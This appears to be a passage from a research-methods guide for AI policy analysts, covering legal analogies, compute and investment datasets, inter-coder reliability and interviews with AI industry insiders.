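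Bullock's prediction about the size of the effect is harder to assess. Bullock wrote that the end of Chevron "means fewer and less aggressive regulations". *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who would find a rise of 3 or 4% in the rate at which courts strike down rules surprisingly small and a rise of 30 or 40% shockingly large. Sunstein thought any narrower range would be speculative. The effect also differs between programmes. An expert told FedScoop that the government's AI Safety Institute appeared to have support in an existing statute, which would make it less dependent on deference. Two years after the ruling, *State Attorneys General Will Dominate Post-Chevron Litigation* (Taylor, Nolette and Frey, 2026) still predicted a dramatic change in state administrative law.

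Bullock made most of the claims conditional on the ruling, which makes them easy to check now. But the copy on LawAI's website is marked as last edited on 23 August 2024, almost two months after the decision, and still describes the case as pending. A reader who relied on that date would get the law wrong. Authors can prevent this by stating the date they last checked the law and naming the pending cases or bills that could change the conclusion. Readers should look up each important case and statute again, even if the document looks recent.

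### Institutional analysis: what the nuclear inspectorate can teach

Some proposals for an international AI agency are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Researchers who cite the agency as a precedent should say which part of its history is relevant. Maas separates case studies of whether attempts to create governance succeeded from case studies of whether particular tools then worked. The agency's founding in 1957 is relevant to the first question, and its inspection record is relevant to the second.

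Case studies of arms control treaties must include failures. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites, but it also ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, whose extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gave inspectors more information and access to more places. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. These cases suggest that inspections need to reach undeclared sites. For AI, that would mean looking for hidden data centres as well as checking the ones companies report.

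The researcher should also state in what respects the cases have to be alike, preferably before looking at how they turned out. Nuclear inspectors benefit from having something physical to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper whose abstract LawAI publishes, makes a similar case for AI chips. It calls computing power detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and notes that very few companies control its supply chain. A trained model is different:

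| What helps an inspector | Nuclear material | AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something physical to count | Yes | Yes | No, it is a file |
| Hard to make or obtain | Yes | Yes | Hard to train, easy to copy |
| Dangerous use looks different from permitted use | Often, for example from the level of enrichment | Not from the chip alone | Only through testing, and not reliably |

The comparison is therefore stronger support for tracking chips than for checking what a model can do. An agency that counted every chip correctly could still miss a stolen copy of a dangerous model.

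Even when a precedent closely matches the AI case, researchers still need to establish why it succeeded. Japan and West Germany accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built no nuclear weapons, but both also had American protection. Cost and public opposition may also have mattered. Sweden, which was outside NATO, gave up its weapons plans in the 1960s, before it came under the treaty's inspections. To find out what inspections contributed, a researcher could compare states with and without a powerful ally, or search government archives for cases where officials held back because they feared detection. If alliances explain most of the restraint, an AI agency with the same inspection powers but no comparable security guarantees might achieve much less.

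Pistillo's memo uses a similar precedent on a smaller scale. The AI Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also treats scientific research more leniently than product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo derives two tests for AI, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a model to have a particular fault so that researchers can study the fault safely would probably count as scientific, but improving a company's products or training process would not.

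Pistillo explains why the two laws are comparable, but the analogy has several problems. There is no obvious AI equivalent of one tonne, and a test that involves many agents may not be "laboratory scale" in any useful sense. The categories overlap even in REACH, which defines product-oriented research as a kind of "scientific development". The most serious objection is that another EU law supports the opposite reading. The recitals of the General Data Protection Regulation interpret scientific research broadly and include technological development and privately funded work. Pistillo discusses REACH for several pages but mentions this only in a footnote. The choice of law could decide the answer, so it needs a defence in the main text. Pistillo presents REACH only as an initial point of reference, and the analogy can support little more than that.

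An analyst can make almost any proposal look proven by choosing an analogy whose outcome supports it. One safeguard is to list the plausible comparisons before choosing one, explain why the others were rejected, and report whether the conclusion still holds when the second-best comparison is used instead.

### How "could" becomes "requires"

Legal claims often grow stronger as people repeat them. Apollo Research's page on the memo says that internal AI systems are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act and that four interpretations could bring them in. A summary in a briefing might state that the Act requires companies to assess their internal systems, and a minister reading it would not know that the point is disputed. Headlines contribute to this. Andrš's title suggests that the Act binds companies that never sell a model, while the summary beneath it says only that such models "may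 still fall under" the Act. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but in December a spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information.

Careful authors keep the source's verb, name whoever holds the view, and say whether the authority is a statute, a court, official guidance or one lawyer's opinion. They should also check experts' statements against the text of the law. For example, Scannell told MLex that the EU's AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market, but Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Soares reports that this power has applied since August.

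Another common fault is presenting a one-sided brief as analysis. Lawyers write briefs to win, which is fine if readers know whose case the author is making. A quick test is to check whether the author addresses the legal text that most damages their position. In the dispute over escaped agents, someone who argues that the Act applies must address "any research, testing or development activity", and someone who argues that it doesn't must address the limit on real-world testing. Publication in a law review doesn't guarantee balance, since students edit most American ones.

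A document can also cover both sides unevenly. Pistillo gives each side its own section, but the section against coverage includes long replies to the objections it presents, while the section in favour contains far fewer doubts. An author can guard against this by asking a lawyer who holds the opposing view to read the case for that view and say whether they would argue it that way.

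## Building datasets on AI trends, investment and policy

Many arguments about AI policy depend on a count, such as the number of models above a compute threshold, the dollars investors spent in a year or the number of bills in state legislatures. Two careful teams can produce totals for the same year that differ by a factor of nearly five, often because they made different choices before collecting any data.

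### Setting the rules and keeping records

A researcher first has to define the unit, which is what one row of the dataset represents. In a dataset on AI policy, a row could be a bill, an enacted law or a single legal duty. If senators and representatives introduce identical bills, a count of bills includes the same proposal twice.

Inclusion rules determine which items a dataset includes. The research nonprofit Epoch AI keeps a public database of over 3,700 machine learning models, according to its *AI scaling* page. It also keeps a smaller list of "notable" models, which generally must have been state of the art when released, or have over 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or similar historical significance.

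Reasonable inclusion criteria can still distort comparisons. Chinese models have been less likely to count as notable, so Epoch AI used the larger database to study computing trends in China. As the leading models move further past a fixed compute threshold, the notable list also becomes less complete for models just above it, because these less advanced models are less likely to meet the criteria or be publicly documented. Epoch AI therefore warns that its projections probably understate how many models will exceed a threshold.

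The next step is to choose sources and ask what they would miss. A dataset compiled from product announcements, for example, leaves out models that companies use only internally. Recording the search terms and dates lets someone else repeat the search.

Two people should then code the same sample separately, using a written codebook. They compare their answers, rewrite any unclear rules and test the new rules on a fresh sample. AI models now do some of this coding, but they need checking too. Epoch AI uses a language model to record the number format used to train each model, and found a 4% error rate on a test set of 192 models.

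An empty cell may mean that the developer kept the figure secret, that the coder failed to find it, or that the question does not apply. Each case needs its own code, and none should be recorded as zero. Filling gaps by rule can also mislead. Under Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, a model with a known year but no known month gets the date 1 July. A count of models released before 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, would therefore include every 2025 model with an unknown month, even if it came out later. A column that marks which dates are guesses would prevent this.

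Finally, the researcher should publish numbered or dated versions of the dataset and a list of corrections. Epoch AI refreshes the download of its dataset on computing clusters daily, so two people who use it a week apart may get different answers. In its study of China, Epoch AI avoided this problem by stating that it used the snapshot from 7 January 2025. Definitions also change. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined its confidence ratings as 90% intervals and recorded the change in a public changelog.

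### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people read 100 government documents and mark whether each one puts a binding duty on AI developers. The simplest measure of reliability is the share of documents on which they agree. But two people who mark nearly everything "no" will agree most of the time even if they hardly read the documents. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

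> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportions of "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 40 | 5 |
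| Both coders say no | 40 | 85 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement, p_e | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

With the common category, each coder says "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The coders' agreement exceeds chance by 0.30 out of a possible 0.50, so kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. With the rare category, each coder says "yes" to only 10 of the 100 documents, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Their agreement exceeds chance by 0.08 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

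Raw agreement rises in the second case because "no" is usually an easy answer, but the coders do worse at finding binding duties. Of the 15 documents that at least one coder marked "yes", both marked only 5, compared with 40 of 60 in the first case. The total can hide this problem, because each coder would report 10 binding documents even though they disagreed about which ones were binding.

Critics of kappa object that it can penalise coders simply because a category is rare. Publishing all four counts lets readers judge for themselves, and is better than relying on verbal labels. Landis and Koch published a commonly used scale in 1977 that labels both 0.60 and 0.44 "moderate", and they admitted that its cut-offs were arbitrary.

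One hundred documents may also be too few. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.76 for the first kappa, but 0.12 to 0.77 for the second. A researcher studying a rare category needs either a larger sample or an extra sample with more documents that are likely to be "yes" cases. The researcher needs to report the extra sample's kappa separately because it won't describe the whole dataset.

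### Estimating training compute

Coders can't look up a model's training compute if the developer never published it. They can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and its utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that it achieves in practice. Imagine a company that trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

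> 10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Now suppose outsiders know only that the company used between 5,000 and 20,000 chips. Utilisation might be from 30% to 50%, which Epoch AI gives as the typical range for large training runs. Combining the low figures gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the high ones give 7.8 × 10²⁵.

That range spans more than a factor of six, but all of it lies between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's of 10²⁶. A regulator could therefore classify the model under both laws without a better estimate, as long as the other two inputs are right. With 20,000 chips at 50% utilisation, the run would pass 10²⁶ operations if it lasted 116 days instead of 90, or if the company used a less precise number format that doubled the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI faced a similar problem with MedBERT, a medical language model. The developers reported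 that they ran one chip for a week, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Those missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

When it has enough information, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations from the model's design and training data, because this avoids guessing utilisation. For most language models, the formula is:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

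Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, counted again each time the developer reuses them. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the hypothetical run. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those parameters. Because the two methods need different information, researchers can use each to check the other.

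If a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves relating compute to scores for models with known compute, then finds the amount of compute that matches the model's scores. It estimated compute for 11 models this way for the China study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left the estimates out of its main dataset as too speculative. Researchers can't use such estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

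Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to its figures. The label describes the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and each label stands for a 90% interval. Applied to an estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁵, the labels would mean:

| Label | Typical basis | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported figures, or only a small assumption | Factor of 3 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
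| Likely | Some important details are ambiguous | Factor of 10 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Mostly plausible ranges for unreported inputs | Factor of 31 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁶ |

An estimate would need to be rated "Confident" to put this model below California's threshold with reasonable certainty. Epoch AI bases its figure for GPT-4 on second-hand reports about hardware and training time, and labels it "Speculative". Copying such a figure into a policy paper without its label makes it look far more certain than it is.

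Errors may also run in the same direction. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high. An earlier sign of this was a note that Willison (2025) posted from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model.

Better training methods are one possible cause. If Anthropic gets more capability from each operation than the companies used for comparison, a method that infers compute from benchmark scores will overestimate Anthropic's compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes a related problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because of later training.

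Estimates from hardware and prices can go wrong too. A commenter on backslashN's forum post had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, the commenter halved the estimated number of chips and changed the assumptions about number format, utilisation and training data per parameter. The new assumptions fit Anthropic's statement, but many others would too, so the fit is weak evidence that any one of them is right.

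If outsiders overestimated the compute of every Anthropic model by the same factor, their estimate of its growth rate would still be right, but their count of models above a threshold could be badly wrong. Such counts matter in current debates. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold. The gap is less than tenfold for the Claude models that advanced the frontier with under 10²⁶ operations, although Sacks could still be right about other models.

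The compute figure taken from a dataset also has to match the law's definition. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's total training compute, while Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately. A single total can also be misleading, because some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 model probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, but had far higher returns per operation.

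Regulators may not always have to rely on outside estimates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that companies that supply computing power could verify a developer's usage without revealing proprietary details.

### Why investment totals disagree

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7bn in 2025 and private investment, a narrower measure, at $344.7bn. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counted $258.7bn of venture capital for the same year in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The data company Crunchbase reported $211bn, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026).

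| Count for 2025 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, corporate | $581.7bn | Private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings |
| Stanford HAI, private | $344.7bn | Private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies with over $1.5m in funding since 2013 |
| OECD | $258.7bn | Venture capital, including investments by companies' venture arms |
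| Crunchbase | $211bn | Funding raised by AI companies |

Mergers and acquisitions account for $214.4bn of the corporate total, the largest figure. When one company buys another, the money generally goes to the previous owners and doesn't pay for new chips or researchers. That total is therefore a poor measure of new money for AI development. It also leaves out much of what big technology companies spend on their own data centres.

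The $86bn gap between Stanford's total for private investment and the OECD's total for venture capital exists partly because venture capital excludes private equity and some other financing. The data sources also differ, as Stanford HAI uses data from the company Quid and the OECD uses data from Preqin. The OECD identifies AI companies by Preqin's categories and an automated keyword search of company descriptions.

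The two counts differ much more on generative AI, for which Stanford HAI reports $170.9bn and the OECD $35.3bn. Even if the $86bn gap between their overall totals were all generative AI investment that the OECD left out, it would not explain this $135.6bn difference. If Stanford's total includes every deal in the OECD's, the two must classify at least $50bn of the same deals differently. Stanford HAI lists a $40bn fundraising round by OpenAI in 2025, which is more than the OECD's total for all generative AI companies. The OECD may have put OpenAI in another category or counted only part of the round in that year.

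The choice of dataset also affects the apparent trend. Stanford's figure for private investment more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, from $145.4bn to $344.7bn, while the OECD's figure was almost the same in both years, at $257.3bn and $258.7bn. A minister could therefore cite a respectable source for saying either that AI investment has risen far above its earlier peak or that it has only recovered. The OECD also warns that Preqin often adds deals retroactively, particularly small ones, so recent totals can rise later.

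Researchers can safely write that AI companies attracted about half or more of venture capital and that most of the money went to the United States, because these sources agree on both points. AI's share of venture capital was 61% in the OECD's count and about half in Crunchbase's. PitchBook, another data company, put it at more than half, as SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reported. American companies received 83% of the money in Stanford's count of private investment, 79% in Crunchbase's count and 75% in the OECD's.

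The comparison with China is less reliable. Stanford HAI's figures show 23 times as much private investment in the United States as in China, while the OECD's show about 14 times as much venture capital. Neither ratio compares total national spending. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184bn into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, but its private totals exclude that money. An author who uses the 23-to-1 ratio to argue that China has fallen far behind needs to include state money or limit the claim to private investment.

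### Counting state AI bills

Counts of legislation vary for similar reasons. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in US states in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted 210 that year. MultiState's total covers AI-related bills of many kinds, while the think tank looked for bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. A bill to set up a study commission, or to control how a state agency uses AI, may be in the first count but not the second.

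Most bills also fail. Only about 20 of the 210 had passed when the Future of Privacy Forum published its review. Even a count of enacted laws can be misleading, because a one-line change to an existing statute counts the same as a detailed set of rules for developers.

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Supporters cited the larger number, more than 1,000 state bills, as evidence of an unworkable patchwork. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. The number of bills did show legislators' interest in AI, but a company's burden depends on the laws that pass, apply to it and require something it would not otherwise do. Opponents of federal limits on state AI laws can mislead in the other direction by counting only the handful of laws for developers of the largest models. That count omits state rules on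 hiring, health care and chatbots, which affect many more companies.

A fairer study would classify each bill by its stage, whom it covers and what it requires, and link identical bills. Researchers could then count how many enacted laws impose a duty on, for example, a company selling hiring software in ten states.

Other common measures track actual rules even less directly. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in the US congressional record had more than tripled from one Congress to the next. This is evidence of attention to AI, but a speech against regulation counts as much as a speech in favour.

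### Incidents and lists of risks

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide whether they qualify and group reports of the same event. This process produces reporting bias, meaning some kinds of incident are more likely to enter the database than others. Journalists readily cover a driverless car crash or a famous company's chatbot giving dangerous advice, but they may never learn that a hiring program rejected qualified applicants, and the applicants may not know either. Events reported only in languages the editors don't read are also easy to miss.

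An increase in recorded incidents can reflect more harm, more use of AI, more press interest or more work by editors. Late additions also complicate trends. The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023. The next edition reported 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies that the figure for 2023 had grown to 149. Comparing the two published totals would have given an increase of 89%.

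A second database can help estimate what the first one missed. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear in both. The second list contains a fifth of the incidents in the first. If the lists are independent, it probably contains about a fifth of all incidents, which suggests a total of 400. But most incident databases rely on the news, so they tend to contain the same prominent cases. That raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The AI Incident Database is better for showing that a type of failure has happened, and how, than for measuring how often.

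The MIT AI Risk Repository collects possible harms rather than events that have already happened. Its researchers searched for existing frameworks that classify AI risks and combined the risks from each into a single database. They then coded each entry by cause, including whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional and whether it came before or after deployment. A second classification sorts the entries into seven subject areas, such as privacy, misinformation and malicious use. The repository now has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

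Each of the 1,725 entries is a risk as one framework describes it, so the same danger can appear many times. A framework that divides privacy into ten problems adds ten entries, while one that lists human extinction as a single item adds one. Frameworks also borrow from each other. The first version, in 2024, had 777 risks from 43 frameworks, and much of the growth since then came from adding more documents.

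The number of entries in a subject area reflects how often and how finely authors have described its risks, but doesn't measure how likely or severe those risks are. Experts' ratings can provide more direct estimates of likelihood and severity. The repository is more useful as a checklist. A company that has assessed its model for cyberattacks and bias can look through the other categories for risks it forgot, although the repository omits any risk that none of the 74 frameworks mentions.

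## Interviews and fieldwork with insiders

A dataset can show that a company released a model six weeks late, but not who asked for the delay, what worried them or who objected. Often nobody wrote that down, so a researcher has to ask the people involved. Elite interviews, which are research interviews with people chosen for their position or inside knowledge, suit questions about motives, informal practices and undocumented decisions. They are a poor way to measure how common something is, because the interviewees are few and rarely a random sample.

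Interviewees also need direct knowledge of the subject. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) examines "shadow AI", the informal or unapproved use of AI tools, in organisations that run critical infrastructure. It uses interviews because logs, surveys and incident data reveal too little of this use. The interviewees were executives, senior managers and other leaders, who can explain how an organisation sees the practice and tries to govern it. But they can't describe AI use that employees hide from them, so a study of what employees actually do would need to interview employees.

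### From a list of people to a finding

The first step is to draw up a sampling frame, a list of the people who could answer the question or the positions they hold. For the delayed model, it would include the safety team, the product managers who wanted to release on time, the executives who made the decision and any outside testers. Listing positions before names helps keep the list from filling up with people the researcher already knows.

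Getting access to insiders can take longer than interviewing them. *In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) draws on five years of research with 86 technology workers. Appeals on social media failed, and a post on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology employees, mostly drew suspicion. Introductions from insiders worked best, but recruiting for a single study still took about a year. *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to Be Studied* (Souleles) recommends finding several public places where members of a closed group gather and building contacts from each. For AI, these could be conferences, legislative hearings and standards meetings. Starting from several places makes it less likely that the interviewees are all friends of the same person.

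Before the first question, both sides should agree how the researcher may use the answers:

| Terms | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|
| On the record | The person's words, name and position |
| On background | The person's words or a paraphrase, with an agreed description such as "a former laboratory employee" |
| Chatham House Rule | The information, but not the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present |
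| Off the record | Nothing, though the researcher may look for the same facts elsewhere |

People use terms like "Chatham House Rule" differently, so the consent form should define them. Under that rule, writing "an OpenAI employee said" breaks the agreement even without a name, because it reveals the speaker's affiliation.

Most elite interviews are semi-structured, so the interviewer works from a guide but can follow up on unexpected answers. Ma and colleagues (2021) describe business leaders as short of time, used to dominating conversations and practised at managing impressions. Questions about particular events are harder to answer with a prepared message, so "Who was in the meeting, and what changed afterwards?" will usually get a more informative answer than "Does your company take safety seriously?" The interviewer should also ask how the person knows what they claim, and record the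 conversation only with permission.

The researcher then codes the transcripts by labelling passages that concern the same idea. The researcher can draw the codes from theory before reading the transcripts (deductive coding) or develop them from the transcripts (inductive coding). A second coder provides a check on reliability.

Saturation is the point at which further interviews stop producing new codes. Researchers can test for it by logging the new codes from each interview. If the first six interviews produce 20 codes and the next three add only one, a gain of 5%, a researcher might reasonably stop. But saturation applies only to the kind of people in the sample, and interviews with a dozen colleagues who share an outlook will reach it quickly.

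Researchers need to check important claims against documents or people with different interests. Many also send quotations back to interviewees for checking, which catches errors and reassures those who are nervous, but also lets them remove whatever embarrasses them. A sensible agreement lets interviewees correct facts and remove identifying details, and the report should mention any substantial withdrawals.

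Researchers must get ethics approval before they recruit participants. A review board examines the risks to participants, the consent form and the plans for storing data. In the United States, a board may find a low-risk study exempt from further review, but the researcher still needs to protect participants. An institute without a board can work with a university or pay an independent board.

Ethics approval doesn't remove every pressure on participants. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), eight employees took part in a workshop at a company where the first author was the AI governance officer. The authors obtained consent, told the employees that declining to contribute data would not affect their jobs or performance reviews, and admitted that they could not make the survey responses fully anonymous. Employees may still find it hard to refuse, or to criticise the policy their colleague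 runs.

### Secrecy and small circles

Many AI company employees have signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) without knowing exactly what they cover. Some of Scheuerman's participants withdrew before their interviews because of legal concerns, and others wanted the researcher to sign an NDA too. One woman had left her company over ethical concerns and had never discussed it. "The NDA is really the fear," she said. It helps to state in the invitation that the study is about how people work and does not require trade secrets. Some universities have lawyers who can assess the legal risk to participants.

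A researcher who signs an NDA may see much more but lose control over the results. One company revoked Scheuerman's access to the data from a project. Another study, on how people perceive identity in computer vision, remained unpublished because the company had not given permission. Published research from inside companies may therefore be skewed towards findings that companies tolerate.

Companies control their staff's contact with outsiders. According to Scheuerman, research done inside a company may have to pass legal, ethics and communications reviews, and the communications review is partly meant to prevent bad publicity. An interview arranged by a press office is good evidence of the company's position but weaker evidence of what its employees think. Readers need to know who arranged an interview and whether anyone else from the company listened in.

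Removing names often isn't enough to protect people in a field this small. A report might quote "a former policy employee of a London laboratory who left in 2025". Perhaps three people fit that description, and their old colleagues will recognise the speaker from the wording. Numbering the interviewees creates another risk, since a reader can collect everything "R5" said and work out who R5 is. Leaving the number off a sensitive quotation protects the speaker, but readers can no longer tell whether several quotations came from one person.

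### A worked case: industry influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies influence American AI policy and what could count as regulatory capture, defined as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. The researchers chose interviews because most information about such influence is not public.

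The team conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. They found interviewees through directories of AI policy experts, relevant employers, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with different backgrounds and ideologies. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society organisations and four with European or British ones. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

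Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy. Interviewees could suggest additions and said which ways were most relevant to AI. Two authors drafted the codes, the other two coded the transcripts independently, and the first two settled disagreements. Wei and colleagues describe agreement between the coders as very high but give no statistic such as Cohen's kappa. They cite research showing that samples of this size can reach saturation, but they don't report testing for it in their own sample. The ethics committee at RAND, where the project was based, found the study exempt from further review.

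Interviewees most often named these channels:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and other events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding, computing power or support for favoured scholars |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold |

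The interviewees' accounts are more useful than the counts based on them. One interviewee explained that politicians feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Another said that companies like to argue over technical details because they have more data on these than their critics. No lobbying register records either, and an official who hears about them knows what to watch for.

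The design supports the claim that policy experts outside the AI companies describe these channels and consider them important. It does not show how often the channels work, or that agenda-setting works best. Interviewees responded to a list that the team revised between interviews, so early and late interviewees chose from slightly different options. Agenda-setting also covers everything from arguments about competition with China to the choice of safety metrics. The interview guide included a question about whether people had personally seen a channel in use, but the published counts don't separate people who had seen one used from those repeating what they had heard.

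If the 17 had been a random sample of experts, 15 mentions would be compatible with about 66% to 97% of all experts naming agenda-setting. The main problem would remain, because this measures experts' opinions rather than companies' success. Measuring success would require a set of policy decisions, a record of what companies wanted in each case and a way to rule out other reasons for the outcome.

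Another weakness of the sample is that it excluded AI company staff. This avoided an obvious conflict of interest. But interviews are especially good for learning about motives, and here outsiders were explaining the companies' motives, with nobody from the companies to confirm or dispute their explanations. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured, which a hurried summary could easily omit.

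Wei and colleagues compared the interviews with public records and press reports. According to one count they cite, industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. This is evidence that companies lobby heavily, but it doesn't show that lobbying changes policy outcomes. Triangulation can also fail when sources aren't independent. One interviewee said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and the paper cites a published report for the same number. If the interviewee got the number from that report, the report doesn't corroborate the interview.

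In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns included "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Narrative capture resembles the agenda-setting that interviewees emphasized, so a different method gives their view some support. That support is limited because policy experts read the same press.

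The other leading group of cases involved companies breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Wei and colleagues' list of channels did not include this one. Researchers' findings depend partly on the categories they start with. The 249 cases are also subject to reporting bias, since they would not include a private dinner that no journalist covered.

Public records allow more direct checks, because a researcher can compare what a company told an interviewer with what it told the government. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators.

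### Studying colleagues, friends and one's own programme

Some researchers study organisations they have helped to run. For example, *Troubling translation*, a 2025 article in the journal Internet Policy Review, covers two schemes that link researchers with officials: the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, set up by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and officials linked to the research institute Data & Society. Three of the article's four authors list Data & Society as their institution. One of the three, Charley Johnson, used to lead the collaborative, according to the journal's author page, *Charley Johnson*.

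A programme's former leader can reach its members and remember failed attempts that no document mentions, but officials may be reluctant to tell that person that the programme wasted their time. The article's conclusion about working relationships also matches the stated purpose of the collaborative, whose members "cultivate trust-based relationships", according to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* page. The conclusion may well be right, but people who had built a programme on that idea were well placed to notice evidence for it. An outsider could test it by interviewing officials who left the collaborative or never joined.

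Membership can also bring formal obligations. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* say that participants had to sign a cooperative research agreement. Anyone writing about such a body from the inside should state whether an agreement limits what they can publish.

Friendships and shared funders create similar problems in studies of AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. The team found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, the AI safety training programme the authors are affiliated with. They sensibly asked interviewees to suggest people who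 might disagree with them. But the published list of participants doesn't show how each person was recruited, so readers can't check whether the authors' contacts gave different answers.

The interviews are most useful for explaining why company researchers and academics disagree. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of AI systems that improve themselves. One PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being derided as "a bit of a crackpot". A survey might have found the disagreement without uncovering this pressure.

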